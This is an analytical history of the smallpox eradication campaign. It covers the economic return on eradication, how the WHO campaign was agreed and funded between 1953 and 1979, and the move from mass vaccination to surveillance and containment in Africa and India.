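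The American figure is much firmer because it comes from a detailed study of US costs in 1968. Vaccinations cost $92.8 million, or about $6.50 each. Americans also lost $41.7 million worth of work through vaccination and reactions to it. Checking international traffic and delaying ships cost $14.5 million, and complications and deaths made up the remaining $1.2 million. The total of $150 million was about 75 cents per person. No other rich country had a comparable study, so the history uses an assumed 25 cents per person for the rest.

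Lost production in poor countries makes up more than two-thirds of the world total and is the least certain part of it. The history's estimate of all costs for India alone is $722 million a year, nearly five times the benefit Barrett uses. Ending these production losses would also not have freed money for a health ministry to spend on something else. The US, by contrast, was spending more on protection against smallpox, a disease it did not have, than all developing countries together spent on vaccination and care.

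### Why one ratio is five times the other

Barrett's papers give very different estimates of the return on eradication. The 2003 paper puts the benefits at about 90 times the costs, the 2004 paper at about 450 times, and *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007) at more than 400 times.

The 2004 paper calculates its figure by taking a saving of $1.35 billion a year for ever, worth $45 billion at a 3% discount rate, and dividing it by the roughly $100 million that came from international sources. The 2003 paper does not explain its figure, but Barrett probably used a 5% discount rate and added the $200 million that endemic countries spent to the costs, since this gives exactly 90.

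| Discount rate | International spending only ($100 million) | All spending ($300 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 450 | 150 |
| 5% | 270 | 90 |

Barrett counts only the international money, arguing that it was the extra cost of eradication beyond what countries would have spent on control anyway. This is partly right, since the endemic countries were already vaccinating. But some of their $200 million must have been extra too, so the right-hand column is safer to use.

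Even 90 may be too high, because it is calculated as if the savings began at once and smallpox would otherwise have kept costing as much as it did in 1967. Some countries would surely have brought it under better control anyway. If we leave out lost production in the developing countries, the yearly saving falls to about $420 million and the ratio to 28. Delaying all the savings by ten years reduces it to about 17. Eradication was a very good investment under any of these assumptions, and whether the ratio was 90 or 450 should not have changed anyone's decision.

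### Why the money was still hard to find

Eradication saved the US $150 million a year, which at a 3% discount rate was worth about $5 billion, or 50 times the entire international cost of the campaign. That cost was less than Americans had been spending on smallpox every eight months. Barrett infers that the US would have gained by financing the whole effort even if no other country contributed. In theory, then, free riding should not have much hindered eradication or its funding, but contributions were so small that the campaign nearly failed.

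Countries may have contributed little because they doubted eradication would work, especially since the campaign to eradicate malaria had failed. But if the US stood to gain 50 times what the whole campaign cost, even a 3% chance of success would have justified paying for all of it. Barrett also points out that contributions remained small even after many countries had shown that elimination was possible.

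Barrett suggests that the US held back partly because it hoped others would pay, and partly because it thought countries sharing the benefits should share the costs. This is the waiting problem from the invented example. If several countries would each gain by paying the whole bill, the theory predicts that someone will pay, but not who will or how soon. Waiting can explain a delay, but not everything that happened here. The US gave more than any other country, yet the campaign met its needs only after others stepped in, especially Sweden, which is much smaller and had far less to save.

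His other explanation is more convincing. The gains were large for each country but spread thinly within it, so nobody opposed eradication and nobody lobbied hard for it. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, which summarises Barrett's 2007 paper, likewise concludes that governments had no domestic political reason to make the extra aid a priority. Few Americans would campaign to save 75 cents a year, and more than a quarter of the American total was lost working time, which did not appear in any government budget. The officials who would have had to find the money were not the people who would have saved it. Barrett's model misses this because it treats a country as a single decision-maker who compares total costs with total benefits.

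*Lessons and Benefits* describes the same problem from inside the campaign. Treatment wins political support from grateful patients, while successful prevention produces only a statistic about people who did not fall ill. Governments and donors also planned three to five years at a time. In most countries it was hard to keep them interested in smallpox for much longer than five or six years, but the Intensified Programme took nearly eleven to reach the last case.

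## How the campaign was agreed and paid for

The World Health Assembly took 13 years, from 1953 to 1966, to commit serious money to eradicating smallpox. Even after that, the campaign's managers spent much of their time looking for money, and they nearly ran out of it when only one country still had smallpox.

### The Soviet proposal

In 1953 Brock Chisholm, WHO's first director-general, proposed eradicating smallpox, at about $131,000 a year for five years. He wanted a worldwide programme that would show every member state what WHO was for. Delegates from nine countries, including India, the UK and the US, objected that smallpox was a regional or local problem or that too little was known about it. In 1955 the Assembly rejected smallpox eradication as unrealistic but, almost without dissent, committed WHO to eradicating malaria, which was far more expensive and much less likely to work.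 According to *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, the chapter of WHO's official history on these years, this was partly because many senior health officials had started out in campaigns against mosquitoes, and because the insecticide DDT was new and exciting, while smallpox vaccine was 150 years old.

The Soviet Union missed these debates because it had withdrawn from WHO's work between 1948 and 1957. In 1958 it sent Viktor Zhdanov, its deputy minister of health, to the Assembly, which met that year in Minneapolis. With his American hosts in mind, Zhdanov quoted an 1806 letter in which Thomas Jefferson told Jenner that future nations would know of smallpox only from history. The Soviet Union had stopped transmission in 1936 through compulsory vaccination, but travellers from Afghanistan and Iran kept bringing the disease back, and the country had recorded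 537 cases since 1950. Zhdanov argued that eradicating smallpox worldwide would cost less than continuing to vaccinate against it. His report allowed ten years for eradication, but the accompanying draft resolution allowed only four or five. The Soviet Union offered WHO an initial 25 million doses of freeze-dried vaccine.

The Soviet government had political reasons too. The historian Erez Manela, in *A Pox on Your Narrative*, places the proposal within Nikita Khrushchev's policy of "peaceful coexistence" with the West, which brought the country back into international bodies. Lenin had decreed compulsory smallpox vaccination in 1919, and Soviet leaders were proud of the result. Smallpox also gave them a campaign of their own, since the Soviet Union had no role in the malaria campaign. The US largely paid for that campaign, and Soviet officials suspected it was a way to spread American influence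 in poor countries. The American delegation said nothing in support of the smallpox proposal in 1958 or 1959. The US government thought the Soviets could help with malaria if they wanted to cooperate on health.

The Assembly asked Chisholm's successor, Marcolino Candau, to work out what eradication would take. His staff counted 977 million people in the endemic areas, excluding China, which was not a WHO member. Vaccinating them at 10 cents each would cost $97.7 million. WHO planned to spend $190,640 on smallpox in 1960, about 0.2% of that amount. In May 1959 the delegates voted unanimously for eradication. None of them mentioned the gap, and they did not set a deadline or ask for voluntary contributions. The endemic countries were to organise their own campaigns and bear most of the cost, so the other governments could vote for eradication without committing themselves to anything.

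### Seven years on almost no money

From 1960 to 1965, WHO and its regional organisation for the Americas together spent between $76,000 and $188,000 a year on smallpox, not counting donated vaccine. For several years, their only full-time employees on the programme were one medical officer and a secretary. WHO's malaria division had 28 professional staff at headquarters alone.

Other governments gave very little. By the end of 1963 they had contributed $7,880 in cash, and even gifts of vaccine were slow to arrive. India had begun a huge vaccination campaign with Soviet vaccine but was still 50 to 100 million doses a year short, so in June 1963 Candau made an emergency appeal. Fifteen countries offered about 15 million doses. By February 1965 WHO had accepted only 6.6 million, from four countries. Some of the other vaccine had failed testing, and some was still waiting to be tested. WHO's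 director for South-East Asia had warned headquarters that it had pushed India into the campaign and would be morally responsible if the campaign failed.

The malaria campaign took money and attention that smallpox might have had, and when it began to fail in the mid-1960s, people lost confidence that WHO could eradicate anything. UNICEF, the UN's children's fund, had spent heavily on malaria and told Candau in 1962 that it would not support a separate mass campaign against smallpox. Candau feared that a second failure would ruin WHO's credibility. His staff believed that eradication required vaccinating at least 80% of the population, and Candau, who had worked in Brazil, was sure this was impossible in the Amazon. The malaria services could have helped greatly, since their workers regularly visited every house, but in most countries they refused to do any other work. In Ethiopia they blocked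 the smallpox programme until 1971.

The number of countries and territories with endemic smallpox fell from 59 in 1959 to 31 at the start of 1967. Reported cases showed much less progress, falling from about 61,000 in 1960 to just under 50,000 in 1964, but these reports covered at most one case in twenty. Most of the countries that eliminated smallpox in this period did so through their own vaccination campaigns, with little outside help. The largest was China, which had about 660 million people and stopped transmission in about 1961. WHO had no firm evidence of this until 1978, so delegates who argued in the mid-1960s about whether eradication was possible did not know about the best example in its favour.

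### Why the United States changed its mind

Soviet delegates complained at the Assembly nearly every year that smallpox eradication was being neglected. In 1965 one of them called malaria eradication WHO's "favourite daughter" and smallpox eradication its "foster child". These complaints kept the subject under discussion, but the campaign also needed the support of the US, WHO's largest contributor.

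That support came about partly through work on measles. In 1961 American researchers tested a new measles vaccine in Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso). The vaccine was popular, and by 1965 the US aid agency had agreed to help 11 countries in western and central Africa use it. The aid agency asked the federal Communicable Disease Center (CDC) for technical help. Henderson, who then worked at the CDC, thought the plan made little sense because the countries could not afford to continue it once American aid stopped. Smallpox eradication would be permanent, so he and his colleagues proposed a larger programme against both diseases in 18 countries, later 20.

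President Lyndon Johnson was looking for something to announce in 1965 because the UN had declared it International Cooperation Year and the war in Vietnam was damaging America's reputation in poor countries. Manela adds that American epidemiologists had by then come to see smallpox as a better target than malaria, and that Johnson's advisers liked it because it was fairly cheap and uncontroversial. On 18 May 1965 Johnson pledged American support for eradicating smallpox within a decade, without naming a sum. In November the White House announced the African programme. Officials described the policy abroad as a way to rise above the Cold War, but they could present it to Americans as a way to win it. One told an American audience that disease and poverty were the "best breeding place for Communism".

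According to *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, the US commitment was mostly a by-product of the measles campaign, accepted reluctantly. Manela gives more weight to expert opinion and foreign policy. The two accounts are compatible. Henderson, who co-wrote the official history, was close to the measles story, while Manela worked from government archives. Neither Henderson nor Manela suggests that the US acted because it had calculated its savings. In 1966 the official estimate of annual US spending on routine smallpox vaccination was only $20 million, and the study that found a total cost of $150 million came later, so the government was less inconsistent than it looks in hindsight. Still, at $20 million a year, about two and a half years of spending would have covered all the foreign aid that WHO thought the campaign needed.

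### The vote of 1966

US policy was for WHO to give technical advice and leave voluntary donors to pay for supplies. But after seven years, donors had not come forward. The alternative was WHO's regular budget, to which every member contributes a fixed share. This avoided free riding because once two-thirds of the Assembly had approved a budget, even countries that had voted against it had to pay. In 1967 the US paid $16.6 million of the total and the Soviet Union $7.1 million, while 52 countries each paid the minimum of $21,320.

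Candau presented the $2,415,000 for smallpox in 1967 as a separate item on top of the ordinary budget. Together the two would raise WHO's spending by almost 16% in one year. Most rich countries opposed such increases on principle, although their extra payments would have been small compared with what they already spent on smallpox vaccination at home.

| | Extra payment in 1967 | Yearly cost of routine vaccination, as estimated in 1966 |
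|---|---|---|
| United States | $801,660 | $20 million |
| United Kingdom | $165,210 | $650,000 |
| Czechoslovakia | $25,440 | $1 million |

The UK had also recently spent $3.8 million on controlling outbreaks that began with travellers.

France proposed a lower budget, with about $1 million for smallpox. The Soviet Union supported it, even though eradication had been a Soviet idea. The US proposed a compromise of $1.4 million. The Assembly voted on these two proposals first and then on Candau's.

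| Proposal | Total budget | For smallpox | Votes for | Votes against | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | $50.0 million | about $1.0 million | 18 | 66 | 56 |
| United States | $50.4 million | $1.4 million | 36 | 54 | 60 |
| Candau | $51.5 million | $2.4 million | 60 | 26 | 58 |

Candau's budget passed with 60 votes, two more than it needed, the smallest margin for any budget in WHO's history. Both superpowers had argued for a smaller budget, but the developing countries, which received most of WHO's help and paid little of the cost, voted the full amount through. The countries of western and central Africa, which the US had promised to help, were especially keen.

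Manela argues from American diplomatic reports that Candau was bargaining. On this reading, he asked for a large sum to show the rich countries that they would have to pay for eradication if they insisted on it, and he may have been surprised to win. The official history presents the separate item as a test of whether the delegates meant what they had been voting for. Later events suggest that Candau was at best half-hearted. Immediately after the Assembly, he told WHO's regional directors privately that he doubted eradication was feasible. In July his senior staff cut the smallpox unit's allowance for consultants from 23 months of work to three, and its research money from $30,000 to $12,000. They restored the funds after Henderson threatened to turn down the job of running the unit.

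The special budget came to less than $60,000 a year for each of the 41 countries where WHO expected to work. Its main effects were to pay for a permanent staff and give the campaign some money that did not depend on donors.

### What the campaign cost

WHO's estimate of the foreign aid required had risen from $10 million in 1962 to $28 million in 1965 and $48.5 million in 1966. The 1966 estimate was still a rough guess. The planners assumed 1,790 million vaccinations over ten years at 10 cents each, and expected donors to cover a little over a quarter of the cost. The table shows actual spending from 1967 to 1979, as recorded in *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* and *Lessons and Benefits*. "Bilateral aid" is help that one government gave directly to another.

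| Source | Millions of US dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| WHO regular budget | 33.6 | 11% |
| WHO voluntary fund | 37.6 | 13% |
| Bilateral aid | 24.3 | 8% |
| Other UN bodies | 2.5 | 1% |
| All international sources | 98.0 | 33% |
| Endemic countries | about 200 | 67% |

The figure for the endemic countries is much less certain than the others because it relies on financial records from Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India and Indonesia and on patchier information from elsewhere. Even so, the endemic countries clearly paid for most of the campaign.

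International spending was twice the forecast, and almost all of the excess came after 1973. By the end of that year, the campaign had spent $46.2 million of international money, against a forecast of $44.7 million. The planners expected to need only $3.8 million more for 1974 to 1976, when they thought a few countries would be finishing the work, but the campaign spent $31.0 million. Adjusted for inflation at the rate WHO used for its own budget, that is about $21 million in 1967 prices, still more than five times the forecast. The final three years, which included the outbreak in Somalia and certification, cost another $20.8 million.

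Most of the extra money went to the last few countries with smallpox. By 1974 the disease was endemic only in parts of Asia and in Ethiopia. Eradication is a weakest-link good, meaning that it fails if any one country fails, so the campaign had to spend whatever these places required.

### Who gave the money

The US gave $25.0 million in voluntary contributions and bilateral aid, Sweden $15.7 million and the Soviet Union $8.8 million. The Netherlands came next with $2.8 million, followed by Canada with $2.5 million. The Japan Shipbuilding Industry Foundation gave $1.8 million, more than the British government did. Sweden provided almost half the cash in the voluntary fund. These figures leave out what each country paid through WHO's regular budget. In 1967 the American share of that budget was about 32% and the Soviet share about 14%.

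The Soviet figure is misleadingly low because nearly all the Soviet help was vaccine. Donors set the value of their own gifts, and most put their vaccine at $10 to $16 per thousand doses, although it cost $30 to $40 per thousand to make in an industrialised country in the early 1970s. Between 1958 and 1979 the Soviet Union gave more than 1,400 million doses directly to other countries, worth $42 million to $56 million at that manufacturing cost.

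That sum can't be compared directly with the $8.8 million, because the accounts begin in 1967 and the gifts in 1958. If half of the vaccine arrived after 1966, that half cost $21 million to $28 million to make, or about as much as everything the US gave. A closer comparison is possible for the vaccine given through WHO's voluntary fund, which received 407 million doses from 1967 to 1979, more than 60% of them Soviet. The Soviet doses would have cost at least $7 million to produce, but the accounts list all Soviet gifts in kind to the fund at only $3.5 million. Soviet laboratories may have worked more cheaply than others, so even this comparison is approximate. But if Soviet vaccine is valued at what other industrialised countries paid to make theirs, the Soviet Union contributed at least twice what the accounts show.

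The campaign needed cash as well as vaccine, for expenses such as petrol, but donors usually restricted their cash to a particular country. In western and central Africa, the US supplied vaccine, vehicles and staff, but its rules did not allow it to pay for fuel, vehicle repairs or the daily allowances of local teams. African governments paid the salaries, and small sums from WHO's regular budget covered the rest. *Lessons and Benefits* concludes that most national programmes could not have operated without such unrestricted money.

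### Money in the wrong place

WHO's regular budget was flexible in what it could buy but hard to move between regions. Each of WHO's six regional directors drew up his own budget and could move money between projects in his region. Only the director-general could move money between regions, and he seldom did. Henderson's unit did not know how much it would have for smallpox until WHO had printed its full budget.

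In 1967 India had 64% of the world's reported smallpox cases, but WHO's South-East Asia office, which covered India, spent only $295,000 of its $815,000 smallpox budget. The office had no full-time smallpox adviser and few plans that it could spend money on. Vehicles took 12 to 18 months to arrive, and WHO had turned down a proposal to keep a reserve fleet like UNICEF's. After some persuasion, the regional director released his unspent funds to other regions and for buying bifurcated needles and jet injectors.

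The director for Africa kept his money until December, when it had to go back to headquarters. To avoid losing it, WHO's finance division used it to cover travel, consultants and training materials that Henderson's unit had already paid for that year from the voluntary fund. This put cash back in the voluntary fund, where it did not expire and could be used in 1968. The division did much the same almost every year afterwards, which gave the unit a small reserve for emergencies.

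By 1969 most countries had started work, and Henderson wrote to a colleague that "the honeymoon is over with respect to finances". The campaign was now short of money, and what it had was still badly distributed. At the end of 1970, with the Americas almost free of smallpox, he calculated that the regional office there could use at most $300,000 of its $569,000 smallpox budget. The regional director agreed but wanted to keep the surplus for malaria. Candau left the allocations as they were, and from 1972 WHO no longer set aside a specific amount for smallpox in each region, so each regional director decided how to divide funds between the campaign and his other health programmes.

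Other UN agencies had done a great deal to fight malaria but did little to fill the funding gap for smallpox. UNICEF gave $428,000 for vaccine and production equipment between 1967 and 1972 and then stopped, because it had decided not to support another eradication campaign. The UN Development Programme gave only $299,000.

### Nearly running out

International spending fell to its lowest level, $5.0 million, in 1973. That autumn WHO and the governments of the remaining endemic countries in Asia began a much more intensive effort, which soon proved far harder in India than anyone had expected. Sweden responded to special appeals with more than $9 million for India between 1974 and 1976. Sweden, Norway and Denmark together gave over $5 million for Bangladesh. According to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, every contribution still took personal and often repeated appeals by smallpox staff,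 although the campaign's leaders had hoped that money would come more easily once success was in sight.

In November 1974 Mahler, who had succeeded Candau the year before, appealed for $3.3 million, and by January he had received $2.1 million. Henderson then found that WHO's proposed budget for 1976 and 1977 cut its own smallpox allocations by 29%. He warned Mahler that governments would ask why WHO was cutting a programme while asking them for special donations to it. Members of WHO's executive board did ask, but they left the budget unchanged. WHO's regular spending on smallpox rose to $3.5 million in 1976 and fell to $2.2 million only in 1977, so the cut did less damage than Henderson feared.

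The shortage of voluntary contributions was more dangerous. In July 1975 Henderson's unit estimated that it needed $1.56 million for 1976 beyond WHO's regular budget and had only $345,000. By February 1976 the only known smallpox in the world was in Ethiopia. Henderson wrote that he could not pay for the Ethiopian programme beyond April or May, and that the money for Bangladesh, where teams were still checking for hidden cases, would run out at the end of March. The US aid agency provided $3 million for Ethiopia during 1976 and 1977, and several other governments helped. Without this help, the campaign might have stopped months short of eliminating smallpox from its last endemic country.

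### Does the US get its money back every 26 days?

*Lessons and Benefits* reports a 1985 estimate that the US saves as much as it contributed in total every 26 days. The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, repeats the claim in its summary of the campaign. Neither source shows the calculation.

The US contributed $25.0 million to the campaign, and smallpox cost it $150.2 million in 1968. If eradication saved that much a year, the US would recover its contribution in 61 days. Recovering it in 26 days would require a yearly saving of about $351 million.

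At least two calculations give that number. One adjusts for inflation. American consumer prices rose by a factor of about 2.37 between 1968 and 1980, which turns $150.2 million into $356 million and gives 26 days. This makes the return look somewhat better than it was, because it compares savings in 1980 dollars with contributions the US mostly made earlier, when the dollar was worth more. The other uses the estimated cost of smallpox to all industrialised countries in 1967, which was $350 million and also gives 26 days. That would be a mistake, because it counts other countries' savings as American.

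Both versions also seem to leave out what the US paid through WHO's regular budget. If the US paid about 30% of the $33.6 million that WHO spent on smallpox, its total contribution was about $35 million, which it would recover in 85 days at 1968 costs. Inflation and population growth have since shortened that period. GAO's *Infectious Diseases* (1998), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, puts American savings since 1977 at almost $17 billion, or roughly $800 million a year, which is enough to cover the original $25 million in 11 days.

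## From vaccinating everyone to finding every outbreak

The campaign began by trying to vaccinate nearly everyone in the endemic countries. By the end, its workers were going from house to house looking for patients and vaccinating the people around each one. The change came slowly, largely because mass vaccination was what health ministries knew how to do.

### The 80% target

WHO's 1959 plan assumed that transmission would stop once a country had successfully vaccinated 80% of its people within four or five years. That figure is close to the critical coverage that later estimates of R0 imply, but according to the official history it had no scientific basis. In 1964 a WHO expert committee raised the target to 100%, because smallpox persisted in parts of India where the number of reported vaccinations was at least 80% of the population. The Intensified Programme went back to 80%, simply because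 a well-run campaign could expect to reach it.

The committee had misread the Indian figures, which counted vaccinations, not immune people. Much of the vaccine was too weak to work, and vaccinators kept returning to the people easiest to reach. A vaccinator who performs 80 vaccinations in a village of 100 may have vaccinated 40 people twice and missed the other 60. In parts of western Nigeria, too, reported vaccinations equalled 80% of the population, but surveys later found vaccination scars on fewer than 40% of people.

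Even genuine coverage of 80% did not guarantee that smallpox would stop spreading. In the Nigerian city of Abakaliki, an independent survey found that a mass campaign had effectively vaccinated 88% of the population, but an outbreak of 33 cases soon followed (Lane, 2006, *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox*). *Western and Central Africa*, the official history's chapter on that region, reports a 1968–1969 survey in which 84% of people in northern Nigeria had vaccination scars. Smallpox was still spreading there in 1970.

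One reason is that an average can hide gaps within a city, just as it can between countries. If the 12% of people without immunity all live in the same few streets, the disease spreads there almost as if nobody had been vaccinated. An outbreak of 33 cases suggests that mass vaccination alone might leave enough gaps for smallpox to survive. It does not refute herd immunity theory, because an outbreak can infect quite a few people before it dies out.

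This problem was harder in Asia. In India, Indonesia and Pakistan, more than three-quarters of the population already had full or partial immunity from vaccination or past illness, yet smallpox kept spreading. People lived close together and travelled a lot. Of 6,227 Indian outbreaks that investigators traced to their source in 1974 and 1975, 18% had come from another state or abroad. In Ethiopia, only 2% had come from outside the region where they occurred.

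Smallpox also disappeared from some places that were far below the vaccination target. Lane reports that Mali eliminated it with only 51% of its people vaccinated. Sierra Leone had the highest reported rate of smallpox in Africa in 1967, but seven of its 13 districts were free of the disease before mass vaccination was due to start there.

### Finding and containing an outbreak

The alternative was surveillance and containment, which means finding each outbreak quickly, isolating patients and vaccinating the people around them. PRI (2013), an American radio network, traces this idea to British proposals of the 1890s. Shortly after the Second World War, the British doctor C. W. Dixon stopped an outbreak in Tripolitania, now part of Libya, with very little vaccine. He vaccinated the people in each tent that had a case, and those in surrounding tents only if he had vaccine left. He called this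 "ring vaccination".

Surveillance was part of WHO's plan from the start. Henderson, who had run surveillance at the CDC, told Healio (2013), a medical news site, that he was able to include it because he helped write the director-general's report. But the planners expected that countries with a lot of smallpox would have to vaccinate widely before they could deal with every outbreak. They believed three things that turned out to be wrong in most countries: that immunity was low everywhere, that cases would be scattered over the whole country, and that there were too few clinics to report them.

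The method became stricter over time. By 1975, containing an outbreak in India involved the following steps:

1. Someone reports a case. Clinics sent in a report every week, even if they had seen no smallpox. Search workers also showed people a picture of a child with the rash, and schoolchildren were especially good at knowing who was ill.
2. A team confirms that the disease is smallpox and asks where the patient caught it. The answer often leads to other outbreaks. In Brazil, investigating one reported case uncovered 50 more on average.
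3. The team isolates the patient, usually at home. Four guards took turns at the only usable door, having agreed to lose all their pay if a supervisor ever found it unwatched. They brought food and water and vaccinated every visitor.
4. The team maps the village, numbers the houses and lists everyone who lives there. It does this before vaccinating anyone, because families then hide fewer people.
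5. Vaccinators treat the patient's household and the rest of the village, staying overnight to reach people who are away during the day. Other teams search and vaccinate within 8 to 10 kilometres, which could mean visiting more than 10,000 people.
6. A vaccinator remains in the village until 42 days after the last patient fell ill. A team then searches the area again before it declares the outbreak over.

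Isolating patients at home was usually safer than sending them to hospital. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* says that hospitals ignored isolation rules so often that campaign staff called them "smallpox transmission hospitals". There was no effective treatment, so patients lost little by staying at home.

Until mid-1974, teams usually vaccinated only the patient's household and about 30 houses nearby. This was normally enough in Africa and South America, although an outbreak might produce several more rounds of cases before it ended.

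The method also depended on the idea that every case comes from an earlier one. If about two weeks pass between one case and the next, a chain of infection that lasts all year must include at least 25 cases. A country with 500 cases a year therefore has at most 20 such chains. Breaking 20 chains is a much smaller job than vaccinating millions of people, if someone can find them. In the early years many programme directors did not grasp this and spoke of "sporadic" cases, as if smallpox could appear without an earlier case.

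### Why it worked for smallpox

Smallpox was unusually easy to find. Villagers could recognise the rash, and people without a rash did not infect others. Most transmission happened in the first five or six days of the rash, when patients were usually too ill to go far. In one hospital study, researchers placed dishes of viral culture medium near patients and detected the virus only in dishes within six feet. Lane concludes that a patient rarely infected more than three other people. Between 1950 and 1971, travellers brought smallpox into Europe 47 times, and on 13 of those occasions it did not spread.

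The vaccine could also prevent illness in people who had already been exposed to a patient, if they received it within about three days of contact. Since newly infected people usually took 10 to 12 days to fall ill, a team that arrived too late to prevent one round of cases still had time to prevent the next.

The programme in western and central Africa fought both smallpox and measles, but its vaccination campaigns reduced measles for only a year or two at a time. One measles case often caused six or more others, and nearly every susceptible person in the same household caught it. Measles also spread in markets and schools, so investigators could seldom tell who had infected whom.

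### Western and central Africa

In November 1966 William Foege, an American doctor, was training staff in eastern Nigeria while waiting for vehicles and supplies. Early in December a missionary told his team about smallpox in a small village. The team borrowed transport and vaccinated people in the village and along nearby roads. The outbreak ended within four weeks, after 19 cases. Missionaries with their own radio network reported two more outbreaks, of 14 and five cases, which the team stopped within three weeks. "We were surprised to have smallpox disappear within weeks," Foege told PRI.

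The team expected many more outbreaks but found none in that area, even though few people away from the roads had been vaccinated since 1950. It then concentrated on the places reporting cases, mostly along the region's northern edge. By the end of June 1967, transmission seemed to have stopped. The team had vaccinated only 750,000 of the region's 12 million people, or about 6%.

This result is less clear-cut than it looks. Some of the 750,000 were vaccinated in mass campaigns in and around the cities of Abakaliki and Enugu. Earlier records suggested that smallpox did not normally persist in most of the region but spread into it from the north. The region had declared independence as Biafra on 30 May, and the civil war stopped the team's work almost as soon as the last cases ended, so the team could not keep checking for new ones. Still, the team had shown that it could stop outbreaks among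 people with little immunity.

In June 1968 Foege proposed putting containment first throughout western and central Africa. He wanted to begin in September and October, when smallpox was at its yearly low and teams would have few outbreaks to contain. Every country in the programme except Nigeria agreed. In the first half of 1968, active searching had found only 5% of known cases in the nine countries that still had smallpox. By November it was finding 68%. Monthly cases fell from 265 in October to 140 in December, even though teams were searching harder.

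According to *Lessons and Benefits*, 17 of the region's 21 countries were free of smallpox within two years of the programme's start in January 1967. This was impressive for some of the poorest countries in the world, but ten of the 21 had little or no smallpox at the start. Containment also became general policy only in the last few months of those two years.

### House to house in India

By the autumn of 1973 smallpox was endemic in only five countries: Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India, Nepal and Pakistan. Simple containment had worked in much of southern India but not in the north, where teams often learned of outbreaks too late because reports passed slowly through several layers of offices. Some clinics also hid cases because their superiors treated smallpox as a sign of bad vaccination work.

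WHO and the Indian government decided to look for cases themselves. Brilliant's *Management of Smallpox Eradication in India* describes the first statewide trial, in West Bengal, which had 60 million people. Similar searches soon covered the whole country, using more than 120,000 health workers. Each worker visited one to three villages a day, and together they could cover a state in seven to ten days. University of Michigan Library's *India Engages the Pandemic* gives the total as 575,721 villages and 2,641 cities. One national search required about eight tonnes of paper forms.

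The first search, in 1973, found more than 10,000 cases, far more than expected. Supervisors reported that their workers had searched 90% of villages, but a separate check found that they had reached fewer than half. From then on, independent teams checked each search, eventually visiting 3 million households in 107,000 villages. If workers had missed more than 15% of the villages in an area (later 10%), they had to search it again.

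The managers also had to give people a reason to report smallpox. At first, health workers who found a case often had to contain the outbreak as well, which discouraged them from finding any, so the managers gave the two jobs to different people. The reward for reporting a case rose from 50 rupees at the start of 1974 to 100 by the end of that year, when some workers earned 10 rupees a day or less. Health workers kept quiet about the reward, hoping to collect it themselves, until the programme offered a second reward to the worker who investigated the report.

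India recorded about 188,000 cases and 31,000 deaths in 1974. Better searching accounts for some of these cases, but there was also a severe epidemic. The official history's chapter *India and the Himalayan Area* calls the first half of that year the programme's darkest months. Cases then began to fall, partly because smallpox normally spread less during the monsoon. With fewer outbreaks to handle, the teams could contain each one more thoroughly. The share of outbreaks still producing new cases more than 20 days after containment began fell from 25–30% in 1974 to 5% in 1975.

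House-to-house searches found 62% of the 3,161 outbreaks recorded in these two years whose reporting source is known. Investigating known cases led to another 29%, and members of the public reported 8%. India's last recorded patient developed a rash on 24 May 1975, less than two years after the first search. There was no comparison group, and vaccination continued throughout. But India had had high immunity for years without getting rid of smallpox, so the searches and stricter containment most likely explain its success.

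### Who deserves the credit?

Lane gives most of the credit to containment. He points to an accidental experiment in West Java, Indonesia, where one district used containment alone, another combined it with mass vaccination, and a third carried out mass vaccination first. The results persuaded Indonesian officials that containment was better. But three districts are a small sample, and they were not chosen at random.

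Lane also cites computer models of a terrorist attack with smallpox. One, by Edward Kaplan and colleagues in 2002, supported mass vaccination, but it assumed that patients could infect others before they had symptoms and that teams would find only half of their contacts. Lane lists eight other studies whose assumptions were closer to experience in the field. They found that containment worked better in nearly every scenario.

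*Western and Central Africa* concludes instead that mass vaccination "probably played the more decisive role". When containment became general policy in late 1968, vaccinators had already reached about 60 million people, more than half the region's population. Coverage was even higher in the places with the most smallpox. The chapter also says that northern Nigeria, then the region's main source of smallpox, did not adopt containment, although Lane counts the area among the strategy's successes.

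Henderson agreed with the official history, which he had helped to write. In the interview *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013), he says that a reliable, heat-stable vaccine and a better way of giving it mattered even more than containment. His evidence is that Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox before they could set up surveillance and containment programmes.

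Simple arithmetic suggests why both sides have a case. The table assumes an R0 of 5 and random mixing. Containment has to prevent enough of the infections that vaccination doesn't prevent to bring the average number of new infections per case below one.

| Immune share of the population | People each case infects without containment | Share of those infections that containment must prevent |
|---|---|---|
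| 0% | 5 | more than 80% |
| 50% | 2.5 | more than 60% |
| 75% | 1.25 | more than 20% |

Mass vaccination therefore made containment easier, even where it fell short of 80%. It also explains some of the slow spread that impressed Foege and others. By 1967 at least half the population of most endemic countries had vaccination scars, so patients rarely infected more than three people even though smallpox could have an R0 of 4 to 6.

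The table makes India look easier than it was, because it uses the same R0 everywhere. If crowding raised R0 to 10, each patient would infect 2.5 others at 75% immunity, the same number as at 50% immunity with an R0 of 5. This fits the official history's conclusion that mass vaccination alone eliminated smallpox from South America and most of Africa, or probably would have, but could not have done so in Bangladesh, India, Indonesia or Pakistan.

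Some of the campaign's staff lost sight of this. In 1972 WHO's smallpox unit proposed stopping mass vaccination altogether. The unit knew this was too extreme but wanted national programmes to take containment seriously. By 1977 some WHO advisers in Somalia considered mass vaccination heretical anywhere, whatever the need.

### What every country had to do

Eradication required every country to stop its last chain of infection and to find and contain any case that arrived later, but it did not require everyone, or even 80% of the people in every country, to be immune. Kenya and its neighbours could stop transmission by vaccination alone, but they still needed surveillance to know that they had succeeded.

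Missing one outbreak could leave a whole region at risk. After Dahomey (now Benin) had its last case in September 1969, western and central Africa reported no smallpox for six months. In March 1970, health workers discovered that it had been spreading in northern Nigeria all along. They ended transmission there within about two months.

After the mass campaigns ended, immunity declined in almost every country as more children were born, but smallpox did not come back. The decline helped the inspectors who later had to confirm that the disease was gone, because any hidden smallpox would spread more easily and they would be more likely to find it.

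## How WHO secured and checked every country's participation

The World Health Assembly could vote to eradicate smallpox, but WHO could not make any government do the work. A government could start late, ignore the agreed strategy or fail to report its cases without penalty. WHO's only authority was "moral suasion", according to *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967–1980*, the official history's chapter on how the campaign operated. Yet by the end of 1979, WHO had for every country either evidence or a signed declaration that it was free of smallpox.

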